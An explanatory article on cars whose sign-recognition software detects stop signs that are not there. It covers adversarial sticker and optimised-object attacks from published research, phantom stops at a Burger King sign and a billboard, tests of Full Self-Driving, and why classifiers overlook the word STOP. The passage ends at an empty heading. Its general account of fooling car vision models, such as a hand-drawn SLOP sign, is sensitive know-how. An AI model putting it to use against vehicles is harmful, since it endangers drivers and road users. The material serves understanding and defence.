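# False Stop Signs: Attacks That Make a Car See a Stop Sign Where There Is None

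## Stop signs, and how a car recognises them

A false stop sign is an object or picture that a car's software labels as a stop sign although no stop sign applies to the road ahead. For example, a car that does part of its own driving might approach a red shop sign at 40 mph. The sign is about the right size but doesn't have the word STOP on it. The software labels it a stop sign, and the car starts to brake on an open road, where a driver following closely sees no reason to slow down. This is called a phantom stop, a type of phantom braking (any automatic braking without a real cause). Some false stop signs are accidental, but researchers have built others on purpose. They call this an appearing attack because a sign that does not exist in the street appears in the software's output.

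### What makes a sign a stop sign

A person can recognise a stop sign by its shape, colour, wording and position. The standard American sign is a red octagon 30 inches across, with a thin white border and the word STOP in white capitals ten inches tall. It stands at a junction and faces the traffic that has to stop. A committee of state highway officials chose the octagon in 1922. One recorded reason was that many drivers had trouble reading, so the shape was meant to convey the message more than the word was. The signs were yellow until 1954 because nobody had a red material that would not fade.

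The word is also the cue that varies most between countries. Most of Europe uses STOP whatever the local language, but Turkey uses DUR, Quebec mostly ARRÊT, Mexico ALTO, Brazil PARE and China 停. Israel's sign shows a raised hand and no word, and the signs in Bangladesh and Nepal have no text at all. Japan uses an inverted red triangle with the word 止まれ instead of an octagon. A red sign without the word STOP is therefore a valid stop sign in quite a few places, so a manufacturer that sells cars in many markets cannot simply require the English word for a sign to count as a stop sign.

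Human drivers also rely heavily on a sign's position, so they ignore a stop sign lying on the back of a truck. Position is not always a reliable cue, however. North American school buses carry a stop sign on a folding arm, and drivers must obey it even in the middle of a block, where no map would show a sign. An empty road is not evidence against a sign either, because the law requires a full stop even when nobody else is in sight.

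### From the camera frame to the brake

Traffic-sign recognition is the part of a car's software that identifies road signs in camera images. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides it into detection, which locates signs in the image, and classification, which names them. Carmakers don't disclose their pipelines, but published designs roughly follow this order, with detection first.

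Software searches each camera frame for regions that might contain a sign. In simpler designs, it then crops each region, resizes the crop and passes it to a classifier, a model that assigns one label from a fixed list. An object detector both locates and labels signs in the whole scene. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which are fast, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are more accurate. Many of the detectors in this research are general-purpose models. For example, a YOLO model trained on COCO, a large public image collection, can label people and sports balls, but the only road sign it can label is a stop sign.

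Each label comes with a confidence, a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards labels whose score falls below a threshold. A low threshold lets more shop signs through. A high one loses real signs that are dirty or far away. (The score need not equal the chance that the label is right.)

One frame is weak evidence, so the software also combines results from several frames. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) expect a car to classify only every so many frames and take a simple majority vote; they used every tenth frame in their own tests. Suppose a car approaches at 30 mph with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. It covers the last 50 metres in a little under four seconds, which gives about 110 frames. Classifying every tenth frame gives eleven votes, so a false label needs six to win. Tracking links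 detections from one frame to the next as a single object, and typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. Some cars on sale keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, a design Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

Where the car has a map, the software can compare it with what the cameras detect, but this is only a limited check. Tesla tells drivers in its owner's manual, under *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, that recent map data improves accuracy, but also that even the newest maps lack some stop signs and that the feature "relies heavily" on the cameras. The software can therefore use a map entry to confirm a sign, but it cannot safely dismiss a sign just because it is unmapped, since the car would then run some real ones. Other sensors don't offer much of a check either. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that sign recognition uses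 only camera images, so lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot correct an error.

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, comes last. In Tesla's feature, the car announces the detected sign, draws a red line on the display where it intends to stop, and slows down. The driver can cancel the stop at a green light by briefly pressing the accelerator, but at a stop sign the car ignores that press until it has stopped. Presumably it does the same for a false stop sign, so the driver has to notice the mistake and take control of the car. Tesla warns that the feature may detect a stop sign inaccurately and slow the car unexpectedly.

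### Which cars act on a stop sign

Sign recognition is common. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 used windshield cameras for it. But a car that recognises some signs may not recognise stop signs. Of the four recent models they tested, three recognised speed limit signs and only two recognised stop signs. If a car only displays the signs it recognises, a false stop sign may briefly puzzle the driver. Other cars act on speed limit signs. For example, Chevrolet offers a feature on some 2026 models that can adjust the cruise-control speed to the speed limit signs it detects.

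Some Tesla cars have braked for stop signs since March 2020, when the company began sending the feature to a group of early-access owners, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual* (2020). The current manual still labels it a beta feature. It works with cruise control or with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-steering function. One edition of the Model 3 manual also lists Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most capable system, among the modes that announce a detected stop sign.

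Mercedes-Benz is following with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from address to address under the driver's supervision. The reviewer in SlashGear's *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* took it through San Francisco at rush hour and reports that it stopped fully at every stop sign on the route. Selected owners in California will get it in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

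Universal Hands-Free, a system from the American electric carmaker Rivian, steers within a lane and keeps pace with traffic. InsideEVs noted that it did not stop for stop signs at its launch in December 2025. EVwire reports that during 2026 the cars began detecting stop signs in the background, in an "apprentice mode", with active control to follow within months. By September Rivian had added stop signs to the driver display. Software updates can therefore change the effect of a false detection from nothing the driver notices, to an icon on the display, to a braking command, with no change to the hardware.

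Tesla's and Mercedes' systems are Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). In InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel*, Mercedes' chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, says that responsibility for what the car does shifts from the driver to the software between Level 2 and Level 3. Waymo's and Zoox's driverless taxis, now a common sight in San Francisco according to Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, have nobody at the wheel to override a phantom stop.

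### Errors and attacks

A false positive is a report of a sign that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is. Both occur even without an attack, and changing the confidence threshold mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has computed so that a model gets it wrong. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual definition: take an original image $x_0$ and add a perturbation $\Delta$, so that

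$$\tilde{x} = x_0 + \Delta, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The second condition keeps the altered image within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one particular wrong label.

This definition fits fake stop signs only loosely, because an attacker who starts from a blank board has no original sign to stay close to and needs only a result that passers-by do not find strange. The other half of the definition is stricter here. An appearing attack must produce the single label "stop sign", which makes it a targeted attack, whereas a hiding attack, which makes a real stop sign vanish, succeeds with any wrong answer.

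In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. The attacker can therefore calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the score of the wanted label, and adjust the image step by step. A black-box attacker, who lacks this knowledge, can feed images to the model and observe its outputs, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Wang and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat to cars on sale, whose software is closed.

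### Stickers on a real stop sign

In the field's best-known early result, from 2017, Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier label a real stop sign as Speed Limit 45, rather than detect a stop sign where there was none. They put black and white stickers on the sign in a pattern meant to pass for street art or graffiti. The most successful pattern worked at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test. When they filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

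This experiment attacked a classifier that the researchers had built themselves, and no vehicle acted on its output, although people sometimes retell it as an attack on a self-driving car. The classifier recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy on its test images, and the researchers attacked it with full knowledge of its workings. They also cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so the experiment did not test detection. When they made the cropping partly random, the classifier output Speed Limit 45 an average of 70% of the time, and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time.

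The same paper contains a smaller experiment that does produce a false stop sign. The researchers altered only the arrow on a Right Turn warning sign, and the classifier's top label was Stop in 11 of 15 camera positions. Its confidence in those 11 cases ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected ten of them.

Later work mostly started from real signs. Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate 19 attacks, and only two, both by one research group, begin with a logo or a custom-made sign. This is probably partly a matter of convenience, since the standard test images show real road signs (the German benchmark has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes) and the obvious experiment is to alter one and see whether the label changes. The gap is narrower among attacks that worked in the physical world with printed stickers or posters. Wang and colleagues list six such works, of which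 five hid a sign from the detector and four made it detect a sign that wasn't there.

Wang and colleagues chose hiding attacks for their tests on commercial cars because these most directly defeat the purpose of the product, and a missed stop sign can mean a collision at a junction. That reasoning seems right for a car that only displays signs, but it is less convincing for one that brakes by itself, because a false sign then endangers people in the car behind, who have no display showing why it is braking. Their analysis also suggests that on cars with spatial memorization, appearing attacks are no harder than hiding attacks and often much easier, so difficulty can't justify neglecting them.

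### Look-alikes, misplaced signs and optimised objects

Reports of phantom stops tend to run together three situations that have different causes and would need different remedies.

A look-alike is an object that happens to resemble a stop sign, such as a round red shop logo, but that nobody designed to fool a machine. The model misclassifies it because its "stop sign" category is too broad, and better training examples might fix this.

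A genuine image of a stop sign can also appear in the wrong place, such as on a billboard or projected onto a wall. The classifier is in a sense correct, since the picture does show a stop sign, so making it more accurate would not help. The car lacks a way to tell that the sign does not govern this road. A crude rule about position would be dangerous because it could make the car ignore the stop sign on a school bus.

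An optimised object has a pattern that somebody has computed to make a model label it "stop sign". It need not look much like a stop sign to a person. Its success depends on the particular model, so an object that works every time in the laboratory may have no effect on a car with different software. A picture of a real stop sign requires no knowledge of the software and should work on anything that recognises stop signs. An attacker could also put up a look-alike or a printed photograph, and the camera would record the same thing as if the object were there by accident, so intent does not cleanly separate the cases.

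## Cars that braked for restaurant signs and billboards

News reports describe two accidental phantom stops in enough detail to examine. Both involved a Tesla Model 3 and were reported within about a year of Tesla giving its cars the ability to brake for stop signs. One car reacted to a Burger King sign that looked like a stop sign, and the other to a billboard with a picture of a real stop sign.

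### The Burger King sign

The first owner was using the beta version of Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control when he filmed his car coming over a hill with a Burger King sign further down the road. Rapier's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign* traces the video to a YouTube post of 10 May 2020. The driver says that the car is going to try to stop, and that it repeats the message "Stopping for traffic control" until "it figures it out". So the car began to slow down and then abandoned the stop. None of the reports gives a speed, so it isn't clear how hard the car braked.

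HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo* describes the chain's signs as circular. The logo at the time had the name in red letters between two halves of a bun, with a blue crescent around them. Like a stop sign, it was compact and partly red, but it had no straight edges, white border or word STOP. The hill may have contributed, because from the crest a tall sign further down can appear at about the height of an ordinary road sign, but none of the reports includes a test of this guess.

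The message "traffic control" could refer to either a stop sign or a traffic light. Reporters all assumed it meant a stop sign, which is probably right. A clear view of the display might settle it, but most people saw the display only in Burger King's advertisement. Gizmodo Australia noticed that somebody seemed to have altered it there, probably to remove Tesla's branding and hide the location.

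Burger King released that advertisement on 23 June 2020, with the line that smart cars are "smart enough to brake for a whopper". An advertisement is weak evidence, and The Next Web openly doubted this one in *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020). But the original video is six weeks older than the campaign and had only a little over 1,000 views by then, so it is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt.

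As part of the campaign, Burger King offered a free burger for one day to people who posted pictures of their cars. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reports that none of the Tesla owners who took part had reproduced the error. This isn't much evidence that the error was rare, because owners didn't have to reproduce it to get the burger. The terms quoted by Gizmodo Australia asked only for a picture or video of a "smart car" outside a restaurant.

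None of these reports quotes Tesla on the Burger King sign or mentions a specific fix. Tesla had warned owners in general terms in its release notes, which someone copied into a forum thread titled *autosteer speed restricted after hw3 upgrade*. It said that the feature would be conservative, would slow down often at first, and would drive more naturally as Tesla learned from its fleet. According to The Next Web, Tesla also warned in the notes that the system still had to learn to tell stop signs from things that look like them. Tesla therefore seems to have expected this kind of error and to have counted on more training data to reduce it.

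Other makers' cars could also accept a sign with the wrong word. The Gizmodo Australia writer drew a sign reading SLOP on paper with a marker, and a Mazda's head-up display showed that the car had recognized it as a stop sign. The trick required no knowledge of the software. The article mentions no braking.

### The billboard with a police officer

The second owner, Andy Weedman, wrote on Twitter on 14 April 2021 that his car "kept slamming on the brakes" in an area with no stop sign, and that it took him a few drives to notice the billboard that triggered the braking. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes his follow-up video, in which the Model 3, with Autopilot on, goes from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road.

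The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, it showed a stop sign next to a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall. The picture had the features that the Burger King sign lacked, but not the setting of a real sign. It was part of a larger flat panel, it was much too big, and it gave no instruction to traffic on that road.

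The billboard case is stronger evidence than the Burger King video because the car braked on several drives past the same billboard, so a few bad frames can't explain the error. Combining results from several frames doesn't help, since the billboard shows a stop sign in all of them.

How hard the car braked depends on the distance it took to stop, which neither report gives. A car that slows evenly from speed $v$ to a standstill over a distance $d$ has a deceleration of

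$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) has to decelerate at about 2.4 m/s², a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, to stop in 50 metres. Stopping in 25 metres takes a deceleration of about 4.9 m/s², which most passengers would probably call slamming on the brakes.

The size of the picture may have made the braking harder. The Drive's *Teslas can be tricked into stopping too early by bigger stop signs* reports that the cars stopped short of the right place when a real stop sign was unusually large. One suggested explanation is that the neural network had learned to judge a sign's position from its size. The Drive could not check this with Tesla, which had dissolved its press office. If the explanation is right, software that assumes a standard height $H_0$ will estimate the distance to a sign of height $H$ as

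$$\hat{D} = D \cdot \frac{H_0}{H},$$

where $D$ is the true distance. A printed stop sign four times the standard height and 100 metres away would then look like an ordinary one only 25 metres away, and the car would have to brake hard to stop in time. No report gives the size of the stop sign on Weedman's billboard, so whether this happened to him is speculation.

The reports also don't say what his display showed or which software version he had. Weedman addressed his post to Elon Musk and to Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, but neither report mentions a reply. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) listed both errors under Full Self-Driving, while the earlier reports name Autopilot. Both cars had much older software than the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that Tesla sells now.

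Weedman expected more training to solve the problem. Jalopnik agrees that this is probably possible but warns that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign with a billboard behind it. A car could in principle use its own movement to tell the two apart, because a real sign shifts against the billboard behind it as the car approaches and a printed one doesn't. Jalopnik suggests putting a machine-readable code on real signs, which would mean changing the signs as well as the cars.

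Pictures of other things seem to cause similar errors. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that a driverless car in London braked suddenly because it mistook actors in a film advertisement on the side of a bus for people in the road. Antena 3 took the story from the Express and doesn't say whose car it was, so it is weaker evidence than Weedman's video. If the story is accurate, better training on stop signs would solve only part of the problem.

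### Tests of Full Self-Driving in 2026

A more recent claim about current software comes from Woodard's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (2026), whose headline lists "misidentifying road signs" among the system's faults. The study behind this November report is by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. The group published its findings on 24 September and summarized them in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026).

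Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km in dry weather, with version 14.2.2.6 of Full Self-Driving. The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* reports that the tests ran from the afternoon of 20 July to the morning of 22 July. The testers kept the driving mode on Standard and the speed offset at zero, so the car was not set to exceed the limit. They made 59 passes through 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit, and counted the results by stretch. They also tested residential zones and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists.

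| Type of road | Places tested | Car exceeded the limit | Average top speed where it did | Limit on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h | Wrong in about 90% |
| Residential zones (20 km/h) | 12 | 5 (42%) | About 26 km/h | Too high in two thirds |
| Cycle streets (30 km/h) | 6 | Not given | Not given | Correct in none |

Some reports, including *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026), give 44 km/h as the car's average speed in the zones where it was speeding. According to Auto.cz, the testers averaged the highest speeds from each stretch, so the car's average speed would have been lower.

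In many of the 30 km/h zones, the car in Brussels read the sign correctly and briefly displayed 30, but then showed the driver a limit of 50, so "misidentifying" doesn't fit these results very well. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the change came a few seconds later, without a new sign in between. To check whether the signs were hard to read, the testers used a Citroën C3, whose ordinary sign recognition read all of them correctly on the same routes. The Tesla therefore seems to discard the correct limit after recognition, when its software decides which limit applies. Outdated map data could have this effect, but the reports don't establish the cause. Weedman's car made a different error, obeying a sign that didn't apply to the road.

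Neither Johanna.be's summary nor the news reports describe a false stop sign. The group measured speed, displayed limits and behaviour around cyclists, so its results provide little evidence about stop signs. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about the study, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, called it a learning system and said that the driver remains fully responsible.

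In a longer test in Queensland, a research team used a Model Y with Full Self-Driving every day for more than 100 days. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports over 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the car showed an important limitation in how it interpreted the road. The team intervened on every trip. The article describes trouble with a small bridge, railway crossings, merging traffic and roundabouts, but no false stop sign. In the closest case, the car obeyed a real school-zone speed sign in the evening, long after school hours.

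### How often it happens

None of these tests gives a rate of false stop-sign detections. Tesla warns about the error in its manual without saying how common it is. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard breaks down collision rates and surrogate safety rates (measures that stand in for collisions) by type of road, by period, and by whether the software or a person was driving, but it doesn't separate out stops for signs that don't exist. Auto.cz also cites Tesla's claim, based on more than 100 million km in Europe, that cars using Full Self-Driving had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas, but that figure doesn't count false stops that don't lead to a collision.

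The two videos can't fill this gap because they show that an error can happen, not how often it does. Suppose a million cars each pass ten red roadside signs a day, and the software mistakes one sign in a million for a stop sign. The fleet would make ten phantom stops a day, but the average driver would wait about 270 years for one. At one sign in a thousand, the same driver would have one every hundred days. Counting online videos can't give the true rate without knowing what share of phantom stops owners film and post.

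That share is probably small and depends a lot on luck. Few people had watched the Burger King video before the chain used it, and Weedman needed several drives to find out why his car was braking. A driver who never noticed the billboard could only have reported phantom braking, which is one reason complaints to regulators can't be used to work out the missing rate either.

A short test drive can't show that false stops are rare, even if none occur. If false stops occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda d$ is about 3. A 400 km test with no false stops therefore rules out only rates above about one per 133 km, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above one per 10,000 km would take about 30,000 km without a false stop.

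Even this calculation assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the roads, but Weedman's car braked repeatedly at one billboard. A driver who commuted past it might have had a phantom stop on most working days, while a test team on other roads could have driven for months without seeing one.

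## Why a classifier can take a red sign without the word STOP for a stop sign

Tesla's software is closed, so nobody outside the company can trace exactly how it mistook a restaurant sign for a stop sign. But researchers can examine public classifiers, which make the same kind of error for reasons that are fairly well understood. The simplest case is a red octagon on a post, with a white border and no word on it. A person might think the sign was unfinished, but a classifier will probably label it a stop sign, possibly with very high confidence.

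### How scores become a confidence

The last layer of a typical classifier calculates one score for each label it knows. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a classifier knows only three signs, and the wordless octagon scores 9 for stop, 5 for no entry and 4 for give way. The confidence for stop is

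$$p_{\text{stop}} = \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{5}+e^{4}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.976.$$

Subtracting 6 from every score gives 3, −1 and −2 but leaves the confidence at 97.6%, because the factor $e^{-6}$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The lower scores might come from an image that looks far less like any road sign, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 97.6% therefore shows that the image fits "stop" much better than it fits "no entry" or "give way", but not how well it fits any of them.

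Most sign classifiers are closed-set, meaning they must choose one of their known labels and can't answer "none of these". *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a security risk, since a classifier trained only on traffic signs still outputs a label for any image. The paper's system has a confidence threshold, which can reject an image that scores about equally on every label (2.3% each with 43 labels), but not a red octagon without the word STOP, because one label scores well above the rest.

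Object detectors are a little different because they can report nothing. Some convert each score to a confidence separately with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so subtracting 6 from the score for stop would lower its confidence from 99.99% to 95.3%. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, have "background" as one of their options. Whether either kind reports nothing for a wordless octagon depends on what it learned in training.

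### Why training can leave the word out

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. If a model that has so far learned only colour and shape gives a real stop sign the same scores of 9, 5 and 4, the loss is about 0.025. Learning the word as well might raise the stop score to 12, which would bring the confidence to 99.9% and the loss to about 0.001.

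That lowers the loss only slightly, because the loss was already close to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the stop score is $p-1$. It is −0.67 at the start of training, when all three labels are equally likely, but only −0.024 once the model has learned colour and shape. So once the first cues work, training pushes the model only weakly to learn another.

A classifier can tell stop signs from other road signs by colour and shape. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) lists a downward triangle for American yield signs and a rectangle for speed limits, so neither shares the stop sign's outline. If only one class in the training set is a red octagon, a model can get every stop sign right without using the word STOP. The usual test wouldn't reveal that the model ignores the word, because the test images come from the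 same collection and their octagons all have the word too.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that the model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but does not define the category. The shortcut is reasonable here, since the octagon was always meant to be recognisable without the word. Engineers still build a preference for shape and colour into new models. The classifier in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) has a module for shape and colour, which the paper calls "the two most discriminative sign attributes", but none for reading the sign. It also uses general image features, which may capture some lettering.

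### Signs with one feature changed

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) tested which features matter by asking image generators for stop signs with the shape, colour, text or surface pattern changed. They made 50 images for each combination of changes and ran them through five object detectors with a confidence threshold of 0.5. They also asked 82 people whether a smaller set of the images contained a stop sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 100 people. The table gives the share of images that detectors and people recognised as stop signs. The figures from Sato and colleagues are for DeepFloyd IF, the generator whose images the detectors most often recognised as stop signs.

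| Feature changed or removed | Detectors (Sato) | People (Sato) | Detectors (Ma) | People (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 56% | Not given | Not given |
| Shape | 66% | 19% | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 88% | 11% | 69% | 28% |
| Text | 88% | 7% | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 82% | 25% | 71% | 37% |
| All four | 32% | 8% | 54% | 16% |

In both experiments, people relied on the text more than on any other feature, while the detectors' performance fell most when the shape changed. Only 65% of the answers about real photographs in the first study said there was a stop sign, which is oddly low, so some participants may have taken the question more strictly than intended. Even so, people's fall from 56% to 7% is far larger than the detectors' fall from 98% to 88%.

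Neither experiment quite tests the blank octagon. Sato and colleagues replaced the word on the sign with another, and they still asked the generator for a "stop sign", which might have left traces in the image that a detector can pick up but a person doesn't notice. They think this happened, and the bottom row of the table supports them, because a third of the images still counted as stop signs with all four features changed. They also trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs processed to remove such subtle cues. Both recognised 93% of the unaltered generated signs. With all four features changed, the ordinary classifier still recognised 78% and the other 61%, so the subtle cues explain some of the effect but not all of it. For DeepFloyd's images, the two classifiers were nearly equal, at 98% and 92%.

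Ma and colleagues optimised their images to fool a detector, so the images are less like an ordinary sign, and the 82% partly reflects how well the optimisation worked. They also made only three images per variant.

Sato and colleagues used detectors trained on COCO. These never have to distinguish a stop sign from another road sign, so the word is even less useful to them than to a classifier with 43 kinds of sign. But they can report that there is no object, which Faster R-CNN does by labelling a region as background. Faster R-CNN still found a stop sign in 96% of the DeepFloyd images with altered text, presumably because the background regions in its training photographs contained few red octagons with the wrong word.

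### Unrecognisable images and excessive invariance

Image classifiers were known to confidently mislabel images before the work on false stop signs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeatedly altered images at random and kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in a chosen label. With a network that recognised handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like static to people but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. With a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, a version of the method that produces regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%.

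Many of the patterns contained a piece of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns to divide all possible images into regions, one for each label. A region can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside the "baseball" region needs the features that separate baseballs from the other 999 categories, but it can lack other features that baseballs normally have. The wordless octagon likewise has the features that separate stop signs from other signs, but lacks the word STOP, which every real American stop sign has.

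Their network for photographs was AlexNet, whose first guess was wrong on 42.6% of test images, but later work makes it unlikely that poor accuracy alone caused the problem. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a more accurate network, wrong on 29.5%, that could also run backwards. They combined the values that determine the label from one image with all the remaining values from a second image, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image but gave exactly the same output as the first across all 1,000 labels. A search method gave similar results on an ordinary network.

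They call this excessive invariance, meaning that a model's output stays the same under a change that ought to alter the label. Taking the word off a stop sign without moving its score much would be a small everyday example. Write $z_s$ for the values that decide the label $y$, and $z_n$ for the rest. The information that an image $x$ holds about its label then splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

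Ordinary training increases the first part but doesn't stop useful information from staying in $z_n$, the leftover values that have no effect on the answer. The word on a stop sign could end up there. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ and penalising the network when the prediction is correct. This is attractive for stop signs because it could work without any training images of wordless octagons. The second classifier would detect the word in $z_n$, and training would then move it out. But the method needs a reversible network, and its guarantee depends on assumptions about how new images differ from the training images.

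Adversarial training, a more common defence, may make the problem worse. It trains a model to give slightly altered images their original label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to excessive invariance than undefended ones.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one of their models would label at least 87% of test digits correctly even if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within this limit so that they looked like different digits. The model agreed with a panel of people on only 12% of them.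 The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for images in which people now saw a different digit.

Other models were tested on altered digits that had changed people's answers. With the same limit of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of these digits. Five defended networks agreed with people on between 8% and 27%, although some of their defences were meant for other kinds of change.

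Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to tidy datasets. In the digit dataset they use, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, though it presumably wouldn't for digits in general. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training set helped, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

Applying this result from digits to signs is an extrapolation. Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to affect photographs too, but noted that in 2020 no model for photographs was robust enough to show it clearly. If they are right, a classifier that still recognizes a stop sign under stickers and dirt may also take a sign without the word STOP for a stop sign, particularly if the sign is far away and the word would be only a few pixels high.

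### How many pixels the word gets

The number of pixels follows from the geometry of the camera. If an image is $W$ pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle $\theta$, an object of height $H$ at distance $D$ near the middle of the image spans about

$$n = \frac{W H}{2 D \tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Take an image 1,280 pixels wide, a 50-degree view, and a stop sign 75 cm across with letters 25 cm tall. At 60 metres the sign spans about 17 pixels and the letters fewer than 6. The strokes of the letters would be roughly one pixel thick, and the white of the letters would mix with the red around them. The last column of the table shows how hard a car travelling at 40 mph would have to brake to stop at the sign if it started braking at that distance, with no allowance for reaction time.

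| Distance | Sign | Letters | Deceleration needed from 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 pixels | 3.4 pixels | 1.6 m/s² |
| 60 m | 17 pixels | 5.7 pixels | 2.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 26 pixels | 8.6 pixels | 4.0 m/s² |
| 30 m | 34 pixels | 11.4 pixels | 5.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 51 pixels | 17.2 pixels | 8.0 m/s² |

If the software needs letters about 11 pixels tall to read them reliably, it can't confirm the word until the car is 30 metres from the sign. By then, stopping requires braking at more than half the acceleration due to gravity. To stop comfortably, the car has to start braking while the real sign and the wordless octagon still look almost the same. It could then cancel the stop once the image is clear enough to tell them apart. The driver's account of the Burger King sign would fit that pattern but doesn't prove it.

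A sharper camera helps, because an image 3,840 pixels wide with the same view would show letters 17 pixels tall at 60 metres. But many classifiers shrink their input to a fixed size, and Sitawarin and colleagues used 32 by 32 pixels. Even a stop sign that fills an image of that size has letters less than 11 pixels tall, whatever camera took the picture.

Training images can also be too small for the word to be legible. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the crops in the German benchmark start at 15 by 15 pixels. If a stop sign fills one of the smallest crops, its letters are about 5 pixels tall, but the correct label is still "stop". A classifier that output "stop" only when the word was legible would get these images wrong, so training on them rewards the model for recognizing stop signs without a legible word.

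### What a missed sign costs

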